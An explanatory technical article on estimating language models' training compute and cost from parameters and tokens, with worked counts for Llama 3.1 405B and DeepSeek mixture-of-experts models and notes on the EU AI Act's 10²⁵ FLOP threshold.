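# Estimating a frontier model's training compute and cost from its parameters and tokens

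## The quantities involved and how they connect

An AI model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Anyone who knows this number can work out roughly how many chips the developer needed, for how long, and at what price. Developers usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders estimate it, most often from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

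Epoch AI, a research organization, maintains a database of notable models, and its *Estimation* explains how staff fill in the figures that developers leave out. Regulators also need estimates because the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and extra legal duties follow (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let companies make the estimate themselves, using any method they judge accurate to within 30%. Independent analysts publish their own estimates, but Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind its Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 took fewer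 than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### Parameters, tokens, operations and chips

A language model is a long list of numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The numbers are the model's parameters, and N is how many there are. Training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts text well. A small model today has around a billion parameters, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion.

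Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. D is the number of tokens processed during training, including repeats, so it can be much larger than the dataset. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion.

For each token, the computer runs a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" is the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part). Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one fused instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts that pair as two FLOP,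 as do most chip datasheets, but some measuring software counts it as one, so mixing the conventions causes a factor-of-two error.

Accelerator chips perform huge numbers of these operations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, though Google builds its own kind, the TPU. Nvidia's H100, a common GPU for training, has a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A training run is one long job on a cluster of such chips. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 of the related H800 for its V3 model. Erben and colleagues note that runs for state-of-the-art models usually last two to four months.

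In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Everything after it is called post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

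Estimates of training compute are given in FLOP, which measures an amount of work, while chip datasheets give speed in FLOP/s, or FLOP per second. The two units differ as kilometers differ from kilometers per hour.

The two quantities are easy to confuse because their abbreviations often differ only in a capital letter. Many writers use "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP and "FLOPS" for operations per second, while others use the forms interchangeably. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, confusing them leads to order-of-magnitude mistakes when people compare papers or plan training runs. The same confusion appears in a legal summary of the EU guidelines, Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, which defines training compute as a "cumulative number of floating point operations per second". Taken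 literally, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations per second would describe a machine as fast as ten billion H100s, whereas ten thousand H100s at peak speed could perform a total of 10²⁵ operations in under twelve days.

Two other units appear in older papers. A petaFLOP-day is the work a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, about 10²⁰ FLOP, so despite its name it is an amount of compute rather than a rate. A GPU-day is one chip in use for one day. The number of operations in a GPU-day depends on the chip, and a current chip does far more in a day than one from ten years ago.

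### From parameters to dollars

Three lines of arithmetic connect a model's size to its price:

C = 6 · N · D

GPU-hours = C ÷ (3600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

C is the training compute in FLOP. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, counting both the forward and backward passes. In the middle line, 3600 is the number of seconds in an hour, and utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, which is below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A GPU-hour is one chip reserved for one hour, whether busy or idle. The chips' speed must be in FLOP per second, not a count of FLOP, so that dividing C by it gives a time in seconds.

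The European Commission works through the first line for an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Six times 3.8 × 10⁹ times 3.3 × 10¹² is about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. If the developer used H100s at 40% utilization, each chip would perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, and the run would take about 53,000 GPU-hours, or a little over two days on a thousand chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $106,000. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combine the last two lines into a single equation and assume prices between $1.50 and $3.00. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 70 million GPU-hours on the same chips at the same utilization. That would take 100,000 H100s about a month and cost about $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

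Every term is more complicated for real models. The factor of six fits a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, provided its training sequences are not extremely long. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so N must be the number of active parameters, not the total. Post-training, and sometimes the generation of training data by other models, adds operations that the count of pretraining tokens leaves out. Utilization varies with the chips, the software and the stage of training. The price depends on whether the developer rents its chips or owns them. When a developer withholds N or D, an estimator has to infer it from indirect evidence. Because the calculation multiplies and divides these inputs, an error in any of them carries fully through to the result.

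### Two routes to the operation count

An estimator can also find C without knowing N or D at all. Solved for C, the middle line of the chain becomes:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

The hardware-based approach, as regulatory documents call it, estimates training compute from chip time instead of counting operations from the model's design and data. Epoch AI applies it to iGPT-L, an image model from 2020 whose developer reported only "roughly 2500 V100-days" of training. Multiplying that time by the peak speed of the V100, an older Nvidia chip, which is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and by an assumed utilization of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

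Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because using chip time normally requires a guess at utilization. Erben and colleagues prefer chip time for regulators, because it reveals less about a model's design and captures all the work done on the chips, whatever the training technique. But it can't separate one technique from another, which is a problem if the law counts some and exempts others. Across 23 estimates for which developers had disclosed enough to try both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

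Individual cases can be much worse, and one of the European Commission's examples looks like one. For a language model with one billion parameters, the Commission multiplies 370,000 H100-hours by an assumed utilization of 50% to get 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. To reach that total by the formula 6 · N · D, the model would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest token count among the other examples. The chips may have run far below 50% utilization, or many of the hours may have gone to work that the formula leaves out. The discrepancy can't be seen from the chip-time figure alone. Comparing the two estimates is a check only if they start from separate facts, so GPU-hours derived from C cannot confirm C.

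### What "training cost" can mean

Even a perfect calculation can answer the wrong question, because people use "training cost" for at least three different things.

The narrowest figure is the compute used in the final pretraining run, which produced the released model's base parameters. The formula 6 · N · D gives this figure when D is the number of pretraining tokens.

In a wider sense, training compute covers all the training of the released model, including post-training. For a while the difference hardly mattered, because pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. Post-training has grown since then. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

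Labels don't help much in telling these two apart. Denain and Wu include post-training in the "final training run", whereas Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning, one form of post-training, in a separate column. The same question came up within hours about McCandlish's figure for Claude. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reported that McCandlish had confirmed that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, an independent analyst, replied there that a statement about "most" models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

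The widest meaning covers the developer's whole research effort: small-scale experiments, failed ideas, models that are never released, and the final runs. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and the final training runs of its released models accounted for 9.6% of it. For two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). Using a research budget as the cost of training the released models would therefore give a figure too high by a factor of between four and ten. These shares of spending have wide error bars, and the shares of operations may well differ, since chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

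A company repeating a run from a known recipe needs the cost of pretraining if it wants only the raw model, and the cost of all the training if it wants the finished one. It can skip the original developer's experiments, so copying a model may cost a fraction of what developing the original did. Legal thresholds also cover all the training of the released model. The European Commission, for instance, includes fine-tuning but lets companies leave out research that improved the model only through what their staff learned from it. An investor who asks what it takes to stay at the frontier needs the cost of the whole research effort.

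Company accounts report that last quantity, or a broader one. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training models at $4.1 billion, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at roughly $50 billion, which presumably also covers running its models for customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, the kind of information that would let outsiders separate research from other uses.

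Without such a breakdown, working backward from a budget to a model's training compute gives a badly wrong estimate. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization on H100s, $4.1 billion would buy about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about thirty times the ceiling that McCandlish gave for most of the Claude models of 2026. The years do not match exactly and the money covered several models, but most of the gap probably comes from experiments and idle chips, neither of which counts toward any single model's C.

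## Counting operations for a dense model

The formula C = 6 · N · D comes from counting the operations a computer performs with each parameter when the model trains on one token. The derivation uses only school arithmetic and also shows which operations the formula leaves out.

### Six operations per weight

A language model does most of its computation in layers that turn one list of numbers into another. Each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers. The weights are parameters, one for each pair of input and output, so a layer with three inputs and two outputs has six.

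Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, and the weights leading to the first output are 1, 4 and 2. The first output is then 2×1 + 1×4 + 3×2 = 12. If the weights leading to the second output are 3, 5 and 2, it comes to 2×3 + 1×5 + 3×2 = 17. Each weight takes part in one multiplication, and each product goes into a running total, which is one addition. Six weights therefore cost 12 FLOP in the forward pass. (A purist would say ten, because the first product in each sum has nothing to join. In layers with thousands of inputs the difference disappears.)

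The backward pass starts from the error in the model's prediction and works back through the layers. By the time it reaches this layer, the computer has a gradient for each output, which is how fast the error would change if that output rose slightly. Suppose the gradients are 1 for the first output and −2 for the second. The computer must now do two calculations.

Training needs a gradient for every weight to determine which way to adjust it. Each weight's gradient is the input it multiplied times the gradient of the output it contributed to. That gives 2, 1 and 3 for the weights leading to the first output, and −4, −2 and −6 for the other three. Training processes many tokens before each adjustment, so it adds each result to a running total across tokens. The six multiplications and six additions make 12 FLOP.

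The backward step also computes a gradient for every input, because the previous layer produced those inputs and needs their gradients for its own backward step. The first input's gradient is 1×1 + 3×(−2) = −5, and the others are −6 and −2. Each weight is again used in one multiplication and one addition, which adds another 12 FLOP.

| Step | Multiplications | Additions | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
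| Forward pass: outputs | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Backward pass: gradients of the weights | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Backward pass: gradients of the inputs | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 18 | 18 | 36 |

Thirty-six operations for six weights is six per weight. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the same split for matrices of any size, with two operations per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Multiplying six operations by N weights and D tokens gives 6ND.

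The two-to-one ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass operations has exceptions. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass gradients to, so Epoch AI puts its ratio at one to one. Adjusting the weights also takes operations, and doing it after every few examples could raise the ratio to three to one. Large models' weights are adjusted only once per batch, and a batch held 16 million tokens for most of Llama 3.1 405B's training, so the adjustment adds a negligible number of operations per token. The model also rescales its lists of numbers between layers and passes them through simple functions. Those steps take a handful of operations per number, whereas a weighted sum in a large model takes tens of thousands.

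### Embedding parameters

The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which puts training compute at about 6N operations per token. N here excludes embedding parameters, so it is smaller than the parameter count that developers advertise.

An embedding is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model starts by looking up the row for each token it reads. A lookup involves no arithmetic, so these parameters add zero FLOP. At the end, the model multiplies its final list of numbers by a matrix the same size as the embedding table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. This output projection takes the usual six operations per weight. Some models use a single matrix for both the embedding and the output projection, in which case each of its parameters counts for six operations.

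Kaplan and colleagues excluded both ends because the relationship between size and performance was cleaner without them. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), the DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla, included both in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The two teams gave conflicting advice on how to use a growing compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of 0.50. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attributed much of the disagreement to which parameters each team counted, combined with the small size of the models in the earlier study.

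Both definitions are still in use. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) counts only non-embedding parameters, while *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) converts older results from one definition to the other before using them. The best N for counting operations is the total minus the look-up table, or the total if the model uses the same matrix for the look-up table and the output layer.

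Even careful counts often treat the embedding look-up as a multiplication. Hoffmann and colleagues list it as 2 × sequence length × vocabulary × width for the forward pass, and the published code in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) does the same. The mistake adds about half a percent to the total for a frontier model, but it can add more than 10% for a model with a hundred million parameters or fewer, because the vocabulary table makes up so much of the model.

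### The attention term

The 6ND estimate omits the multiplications in attention that involve no parameters. Attention is the step that lets a model use earlier words when it predicts the next one. In each layer, the model uses its weights to compute three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. 6ND already includes this computation. Without using any parameters, the model then compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens in the sequence to get relevance scores, and uses the scores to form a weighted sum of the values.

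Comparing one query with one key takes about 2 × width operations, where the width is the length of the list that represents a token inside the model. Comparing it with every key in the sequence takes 2 × width × sequence length, and the weighted sum of the values takes the same again. That makes 4 × width × sequence length per layer in the forward pass. The backward pass costs twice as much, as it does for weights, so the total is:

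attention FLOP per token = 12 × layers × width × sequence length

Models split this work among many attention heads, each handling a slice of the width, but the total stays the same. In many recent models, including Llama 3.1, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Sharing saves memory and removes some weights, but it doesn't shrink the attention term, because each query head still makes all its own comparisons, as the operation count in *Sim-FA* (2026) shows.

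Training masks all later positions so that the model can't use the token it is learning to predict. In a sequence of n tokens, the average token therefore attends to (n + 1)/2 positions, counting itself. Software that skips the masked positions does about half the attention computation, so the 12 becomes a 6.

Published counts use different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues give a forward-pass term that corresponds to 6, and Hoffmann and colleagues give one that corresponds to 12. The papers on FlashAttention, widely used software for this step, also differ. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) keeps the 12 for consistency with earlier papers while acknowledging the case for halving it, and *FlashAttention-3* (2024) halves it. An estimator who doesn't know which software a developer used can give both figures as a range.

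Whether any of this matters depends on how long the sequences are compared with the model's width. A standard layer has about 12 × width² weights, which cost 72 × width² operations per token. Dividing the attention term by that leaves:

attention ÷ weights = sequence length ÷ (6 × width)

Skipping masked positions changes the 6 in the formula above to a 12. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the attention term, calling it relatively small for any model wider than a twelfth of its sequence length. That threshold is too low, because at exactly a twelfth, attention would take as much compute as all the weights. This did no harm in their case because most of their sequences were 1,024 tokens long, which puts the threshold at about 85, and most of their models were far wider. How To Scale Your Model has an 8 instead of the 6 because it assumes layers with more weights for their width.

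### How close 6ND comes to a full count

Hoffmann and colleagues compared 6ND with a term-by-term count for six models.

| Parameters | Full count ÷ 6ND |
|---|---|
| 73 million | 1.03 |
| 305 million | 1.10 |
| 552 million | 1.08 |
| 1.1 billion | 1.04 |
| 1.6 billion | 1.03 |
| 6.8 billion | 0.99 |

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, calls the differences between its detailed count and the approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token very small. The detailed method gives 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP for training Gopher, while DeepMind's earlier paper on that model gives 5.76 × 10²³. The two counts differ by 9%, even though DeepMind had every detail of the model.

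The table probably overstates the formula's accuracy for small models. If we recompute the ratios from the dimensions printed beside them, assuming sequences of 2,048 tokens, they match the published values only when both vocabulary terms are left out, although the accompanying text lists both. The model does have to compute the output projection, and including it with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens raises the 73-million-parameter model's ratio from 1.03 to about 1.3. The 6.8-billion-parameter model's ratio barely changes, to 1.01.

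*Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of very deep and narrow models, has a more extreme case. One of its models has 75.5 million parameters, 49.8 million of them outside the embeddings, and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens. The 6ND estimate is 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 4.5 × 10¹⁷ without the embedding parameters. The detailed count is 1.25 × 10¹⁸, nearly twice the larger estimate. The model is 63 layers deep but only 256 numbers wide, so attention takes more operations than the weights do.

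These errors shrink as models grow. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), whose experiments used small models, works out how fast for a family of models with fixed proportions:

forward FLOP per token = 2N × (1 + a × sequence length ÷ N^(1/3) + b × vocabulary ÷ N^(2/3))

Here a and b are constants set by the model's proportions, and N leaves out the embeddings. If sequence length and vocabulary size stay the same, a model with a thousand times more parameters has a tenth of the attention overhead and a hundredth of the vocabulary overhead. So 6ND can be badly wrong for a small research model but accurate to within a few percent for a frontier model with short sequences.

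### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about its largest Llama 3.1 model to do the whole count by hand. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and it trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, almost all in sequences of 8,192. The short formula gives:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The dimensions also give a check on N. In each layer, the matrices that produce queries and combine the heads' results have 16,384² weights each, or 537 million together. The matrices for the shared keys and values add 34 million. The rest of the layer is a feed-forward block with three matrices of 16,384 by 53,248, or 2.62 billion weights. That makes 3.19 billion per layer and 401.7 billion for all 126. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens needs a matrix of 2.1 billion weights, and two of these bring the total to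 405.8 billion. With only one, the total would be under 404 billion, so the model evidently has separate input and output matrices.

The attention term per token is 12 × 126 × 16,384 × 8,192, or 2.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The next table combines the parts, and its last two rows are alternatives.

| Part of the model | Parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP for 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the 126 layers | 401.7 billion | 2.41 × 10¹² | 3.76 × 10²⁵ |
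| Embedding look-up | 2.1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Output projection | 2.1 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.02 × 10²⁵ |
| Attention, skipping masked positions | none | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 0.16 × 10²⁵ |
| Attention, all positions | none | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 0.32 × 10²⁵ |

The full count is 3.9 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Attention adds 4% to the result of 6ND if the software skips masked positions and 8% if it doesn't. Excluding the look-up table subtracts half a percent. Meta's figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the company seems to have used 6ND and left out attention.

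Attention compute may be lower still. Developers pack several short documents into one training sequence, and Meta masked positions in other documents as well as later positions. Software that skips all the masked positions does less than half of the full attention computation, though how much less depends on the lengths of the documents.

### Longer sequences

The weights require the same compute per token at any sequence length, but the attention term grows in proportion to the length. Llama 3.1's longest training sequences had 131,072 tokens, sixteen times the usual 8,192. At that length, attention requires 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP per token if the software computes every position, a third more than the weights. If the software skips masked positions, attention requires about two-thirds as much compute as the weights. A token in a 128K sequence therefore requires between 1.7 and 2.3 times the 6N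 estimate.

For this reason, Meta left long sequences until near the end of pretraining. It then raised the length from 8K to 128K in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens. If all those tokens had been in full-length sequences, the additional attention would have taken 1.2 to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3 to 6% of the whole run. The real figure must be lower, since the length rose gradually.

Meta's paper doesn't make entirely clear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include these 800 billion. It describes the long-context stage as following the main one, which suggests that they are extra. If so, passing them through the weights adds another 5%. If we assume the most compute on every uncertain point (all positions computed, every long-context token at full length, none of them in the 15.6 trillion), the total is about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth more than 6ND.

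An error of a fifth is tolerable for most purposes, but only because Meta trained so little on long sequences. For a model that trains mainly on sequences longer than its width, an estimator should calculate the attention term, unless the model uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones.

### Multiply-adds, repeated data and recomputation

Some mistakes in the basic count matter more than the attention and embedding corrections. The easiest to make is a factor-of-two error over whether a multiplication and an addition count as two operations or one. Current papers still differ on this. *MassAlloc Attention* (2026) counts the pair as two FLOP, while *Reviser* (2026) counts it as one unit of compute but still labels its totals FLOPs. Counting the pair as one would turn a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP into one of 7.5 × 10²⁴, below the threshold in the EU's AI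 Act. If a paper doesn't state its convention, a quick test is to divide the forward-pass count for one token by the number of parameters. For a large dense model with short sequences, the result should be close to 2. If it is close to 1, the total needs doubling.

Repeated data can make an estimate too high or too low, because D includes repeats and the size of a dataset does not. In training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues went through their copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times but used only 13% of their code from GitHub. Epoch AI's formula multiplies by the number of passes, or epochs, which is correct when the token count is the size of the dataset. If a developer reports the tokens processed, that number already includes the repeats, and multiplying by epochs counts them twice.

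Repeating training text also changes how much performance a given amount of compute produces. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that researchers calibrated the usual laws relating compute to performance on runs that used each piece of text once. Processing a repeated token takes exactly as much compute as processing a new one, even if the model learns less from it.

Multiplying the tokens in a batch by the number of training steps gives the total tokens processed, without needing the number of epochs, provided that the batch size stayed constant. Llama 3.1 405B's final batch size was 16 million tokens, but its batches were at most half that size for the first 2.87 trillion tokens. Multiplying the final batch size by the 1.2 million steps Meta planned for the main schedule gives 19 trillion tokens. Allowing for the smaller early batches gives 16 to 17 trillion,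 much closer to the reported 15.6 trillion.

Finally, some papers use a factor of eight instead of six because they count a second forward pass. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the first one, and storing them can take a lot of memory. *How To Scale Your Model* gives a figure of 84 terabytes for a batch of four million tokens in a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192. To save memory, developers often discard most of these results and recompute them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per weight, which brings the total to eight. The influential *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan et al., 2021) counts this way.

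Recomputation can raise the count to at most eight operations per parameter per token, because the extra work never exceeds one full forward pass, as EleutherAI's *Transformer Math 101* (2023) notes. The extra work can also be much smaller. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a selective method that repeats only the attention comparisons and weighted sums, which would add less than a tenth at 8,192 tokens for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B. FlashAttention always recomputes its relevance scores, so its backward pass takes 2.5 times as many operations as its forward pass instead of twice as many.

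*Reducing Activation Recomputation* calls the operations that the mathematics requires model FLOPs, and all the operations the chips execute hardware FLOPs. Training compute normally means model FLOPs, because two developers who train identical models on identical data should get the same number, however much memory their chips have. Using a factor of eight instead of six makes the estimate a third too high. For Llama 3.1 405B, the result would be 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would not match the hardware FLOPs either, because Meta trained on 8K sequences without this kind of recomputation.

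A reported speed can also include recomputation, which is easy to miss and raises the count from 6ND to 8ND. Narayanan and colleagues included it when they reported 502 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a model with a trillion parameters. Multiplying that speed by the length of a run gives hardware FLOPs, which must be reduced by about a quarter to match 6ND.

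## Counting operations for a mixture-of-experts model

The formula 6 · N · D works for a mixture-of-experts model if N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses on any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, four times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and it trained on twice as many tokens. Its pretraining still took only about a quarter as many operations, because only 49 billion of its parameters are active.

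### How a token passes through the experts

Each layer of a dense model passes every token through attention and then through a feed-forward block, which holds most of the layer's weights. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Each of V4-Pro's 61 layers has 384 routed experts, of which it uses six per token, and one shared expert that processes every token.

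NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) divides the work of such a layer into four steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by a matrix with one column per expert. This gives every expert a score, and the router keeps the experts with the highest scores.
2. The token's chip sends copies of the list to the chips that hold those experts.
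3. Each chosen expert processes the list as an ordinary feed-forward block would.
4. The results travel back to the original chip, which adds them up in proportion to the scores and then adds the shared expert's output.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the scores for one token are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The router picks the first and third experts. Dividing their scores by their sum, 1.5, gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for combining their outputs. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a router of this kind. To spread the work evenly, it adds a bonus to the scores of underused experts when it picks, but the weights are calculated from the original scores. The bonus changes which experts process a token but not how many, so it doesn't affect the operation count.

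Every weight in a chosen expert takes part in the usual six operations. A weight in any other expert takes part in none. It multiplies nothing in the forward pass, and because it had no influence on the prediction, it needs no gradient in the backward pass. The formula becomes:

C = 6 · active parameters · D

D is still the full number of training tokens, even though each of V4-Pro's routed experts processes only one token in 64 on average. The active parameter count already accounts for that.

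### Rebuilding the active count of V4-Pro

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the model's dimensions, so anyone can check the 49 billion figure. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 (the model's width) by 3,072 (the expert's width), or 66 million weights in total. Seven experts in each of 61 layers come to 28.2 billion weights.

Most of the remaining active parameters are in attention, and these are harder to guess. V4-Pro has 128 query heads of 512 numbers each, or 65,536 in total, about nine times the model's width of 7,168. To save weights, it produces them in two steps. One matrix shrinks the token's list to 1,536 numbers, and a second expands it to 65,536. Two more steps turn the heads' results back into a list of 7,168. The matrices for these four steps have 296 million weights per layer. The matrices for keys, values and sparse attention add about 23 million per layer on average.

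| Part of V4-Pro | Active parameters |
|---|---|
| Six routed experts per layer | 24.2 billion |
| One shared expert per layer | 4.0 billion |
| Attention: queries and outputs | 18.1 billion |
| Attention: keys, values and selection | 1.4 billion |
| Routers | 0.2 billion |
| Output projection | 0.9 billion |
| Total | 48.8 billion |

The total agrees with DeepSeek's figure. The same dimensions account for the model's advertised size, since the 385 experts in each of the 61 layers have 1.55 trillion weights in total.

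An estimator who didn't know the attention details would assume a standard attention block, which has about 4 × width² weights. That would put V4-Pro's active parameter count at 42 billion, about 15% too low.

### Operation counts for four models

For V4-Pro, 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The next table repeats the calculation for the smaller V4-Flash, the later V4.1-Flash, and Trinity Large, the model Sirovatka and colleagues describe. The last column shows the result of using total parameters by mistake.

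| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | C in FLOP | C from total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

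The mistake makes V4-Pro's count 33 times too high and V4-Flash's 22 times too high. It would also put all four models far above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act.

DeepSeek's own figures for an earlier model, V3, provide a check on the method. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per token in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Multiplying V3's 37 billion active parameters by six gives 222 billion. The remaining 28 billion is about what V3's attention takes at that length if the software skips masked positions.

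The comparison is less convincing for dense models. It gives 394 billion FLOP per token for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, 9% below 6N. A detailed count should normally exceed 6N at this size because it includes attention, and leaving out the embedding table would explain only a small part of the gap.

### What "active" leaves open

Developers differ in which parameters they count as active. V4-Pro's 49 billion seems to include the output projection but not the embedding table, since adding the table's 0.9 billion would bring the rebuilt total to 49.7 billion, which rounds to 50. Leaving out the embedding table is right for counting operations, as it is for a dense model.

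The documentation for V3 is unclear about which parameters the active count includes. A proposed edit to DeepSeek's description of the model's weights would replace an active count of 36.6 billion, which includes the output projection, with one of 36.7 billion, which supposedly also includes the embedding table. The table has 0.9 billion parameters, so the second figure should be 37.5 billion. Whether the table is counted changes the operation count by less than 3%.

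An estimate that includes V4-Pro's six active routed experts but omits its shared expert misses 4 billion parameters, or 8% of the active count. The routers are negligible by comparison, and the model's first three layers pick experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity instead of by scores.

Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can process in a batch. Tokens over the limit skip that expert, so the true count falls below six operations per active parameter. Others pad each expert's input to a fixed size, which increases the operations the chips perform but not the model FLOPs. By default, NVIDIA's software processes every token the router assigns.

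#### Multi-token prediction

V3 and V4 have an additional module that learns to predict the token after the next one. The module runs throughout pretraining, but the headline active parameter count excludes it. In V3 it has 1.5 billion active parameters, which raises the operation count by about 4%. More than half of these parameters are in the output projection, which the module shares with the main model. Sharing this matrix saves memory but doesn't reduce the operation count, because the module has to multiply by it again.

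V4-Pro also has one such module. If it consists of one more layer and a second use of the output projection, it has about 1.7 billion active parameters and adds 3.5%. V4.1-Flash had no such module during its main pretraining. DeepSeek trained a separate component for drafting tokens afterward, with the main model's weights fixed.

Published parameter counts for V3 differ because NVIDIA's figure of 685 billion includes the prediction module, while the main model alone has 671 billion.

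#### Models with two active counts

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek gives two active parameter counts for the model, 8 billion and 16 billion. They refer to two stages of using the finished model: prefill, when it reads the user's prompt, and decode, when it writes the answer one token at a time.

V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. The upper 20 take their keys and values for long-range attention from the output of layer 20 instead of computing them from their own inputs. The model can therefore process nearly all of a prompt with only the lower 20 layers, which use 8 billion parameters per token. Generating a token requires all 40 layers and 16 billion parameters.

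DeepSeek doesn't give an activated-parameter count for training, but the design implies 16 billion. During training the model predicts the next token at every position, and predictions come only from the top layer, so every token must pass through all 40 layers. The published dimensions support this count, since the experts, the main attention matrices and the output projection across 40 layers have about 15.5 billion weights. Using 8 billion would halve the estimate, to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek also describes the model as having a quarter of V4-Pro's activated parameters, which would be about 12 billion. That is the average of the two counts and is wrong for either stage.

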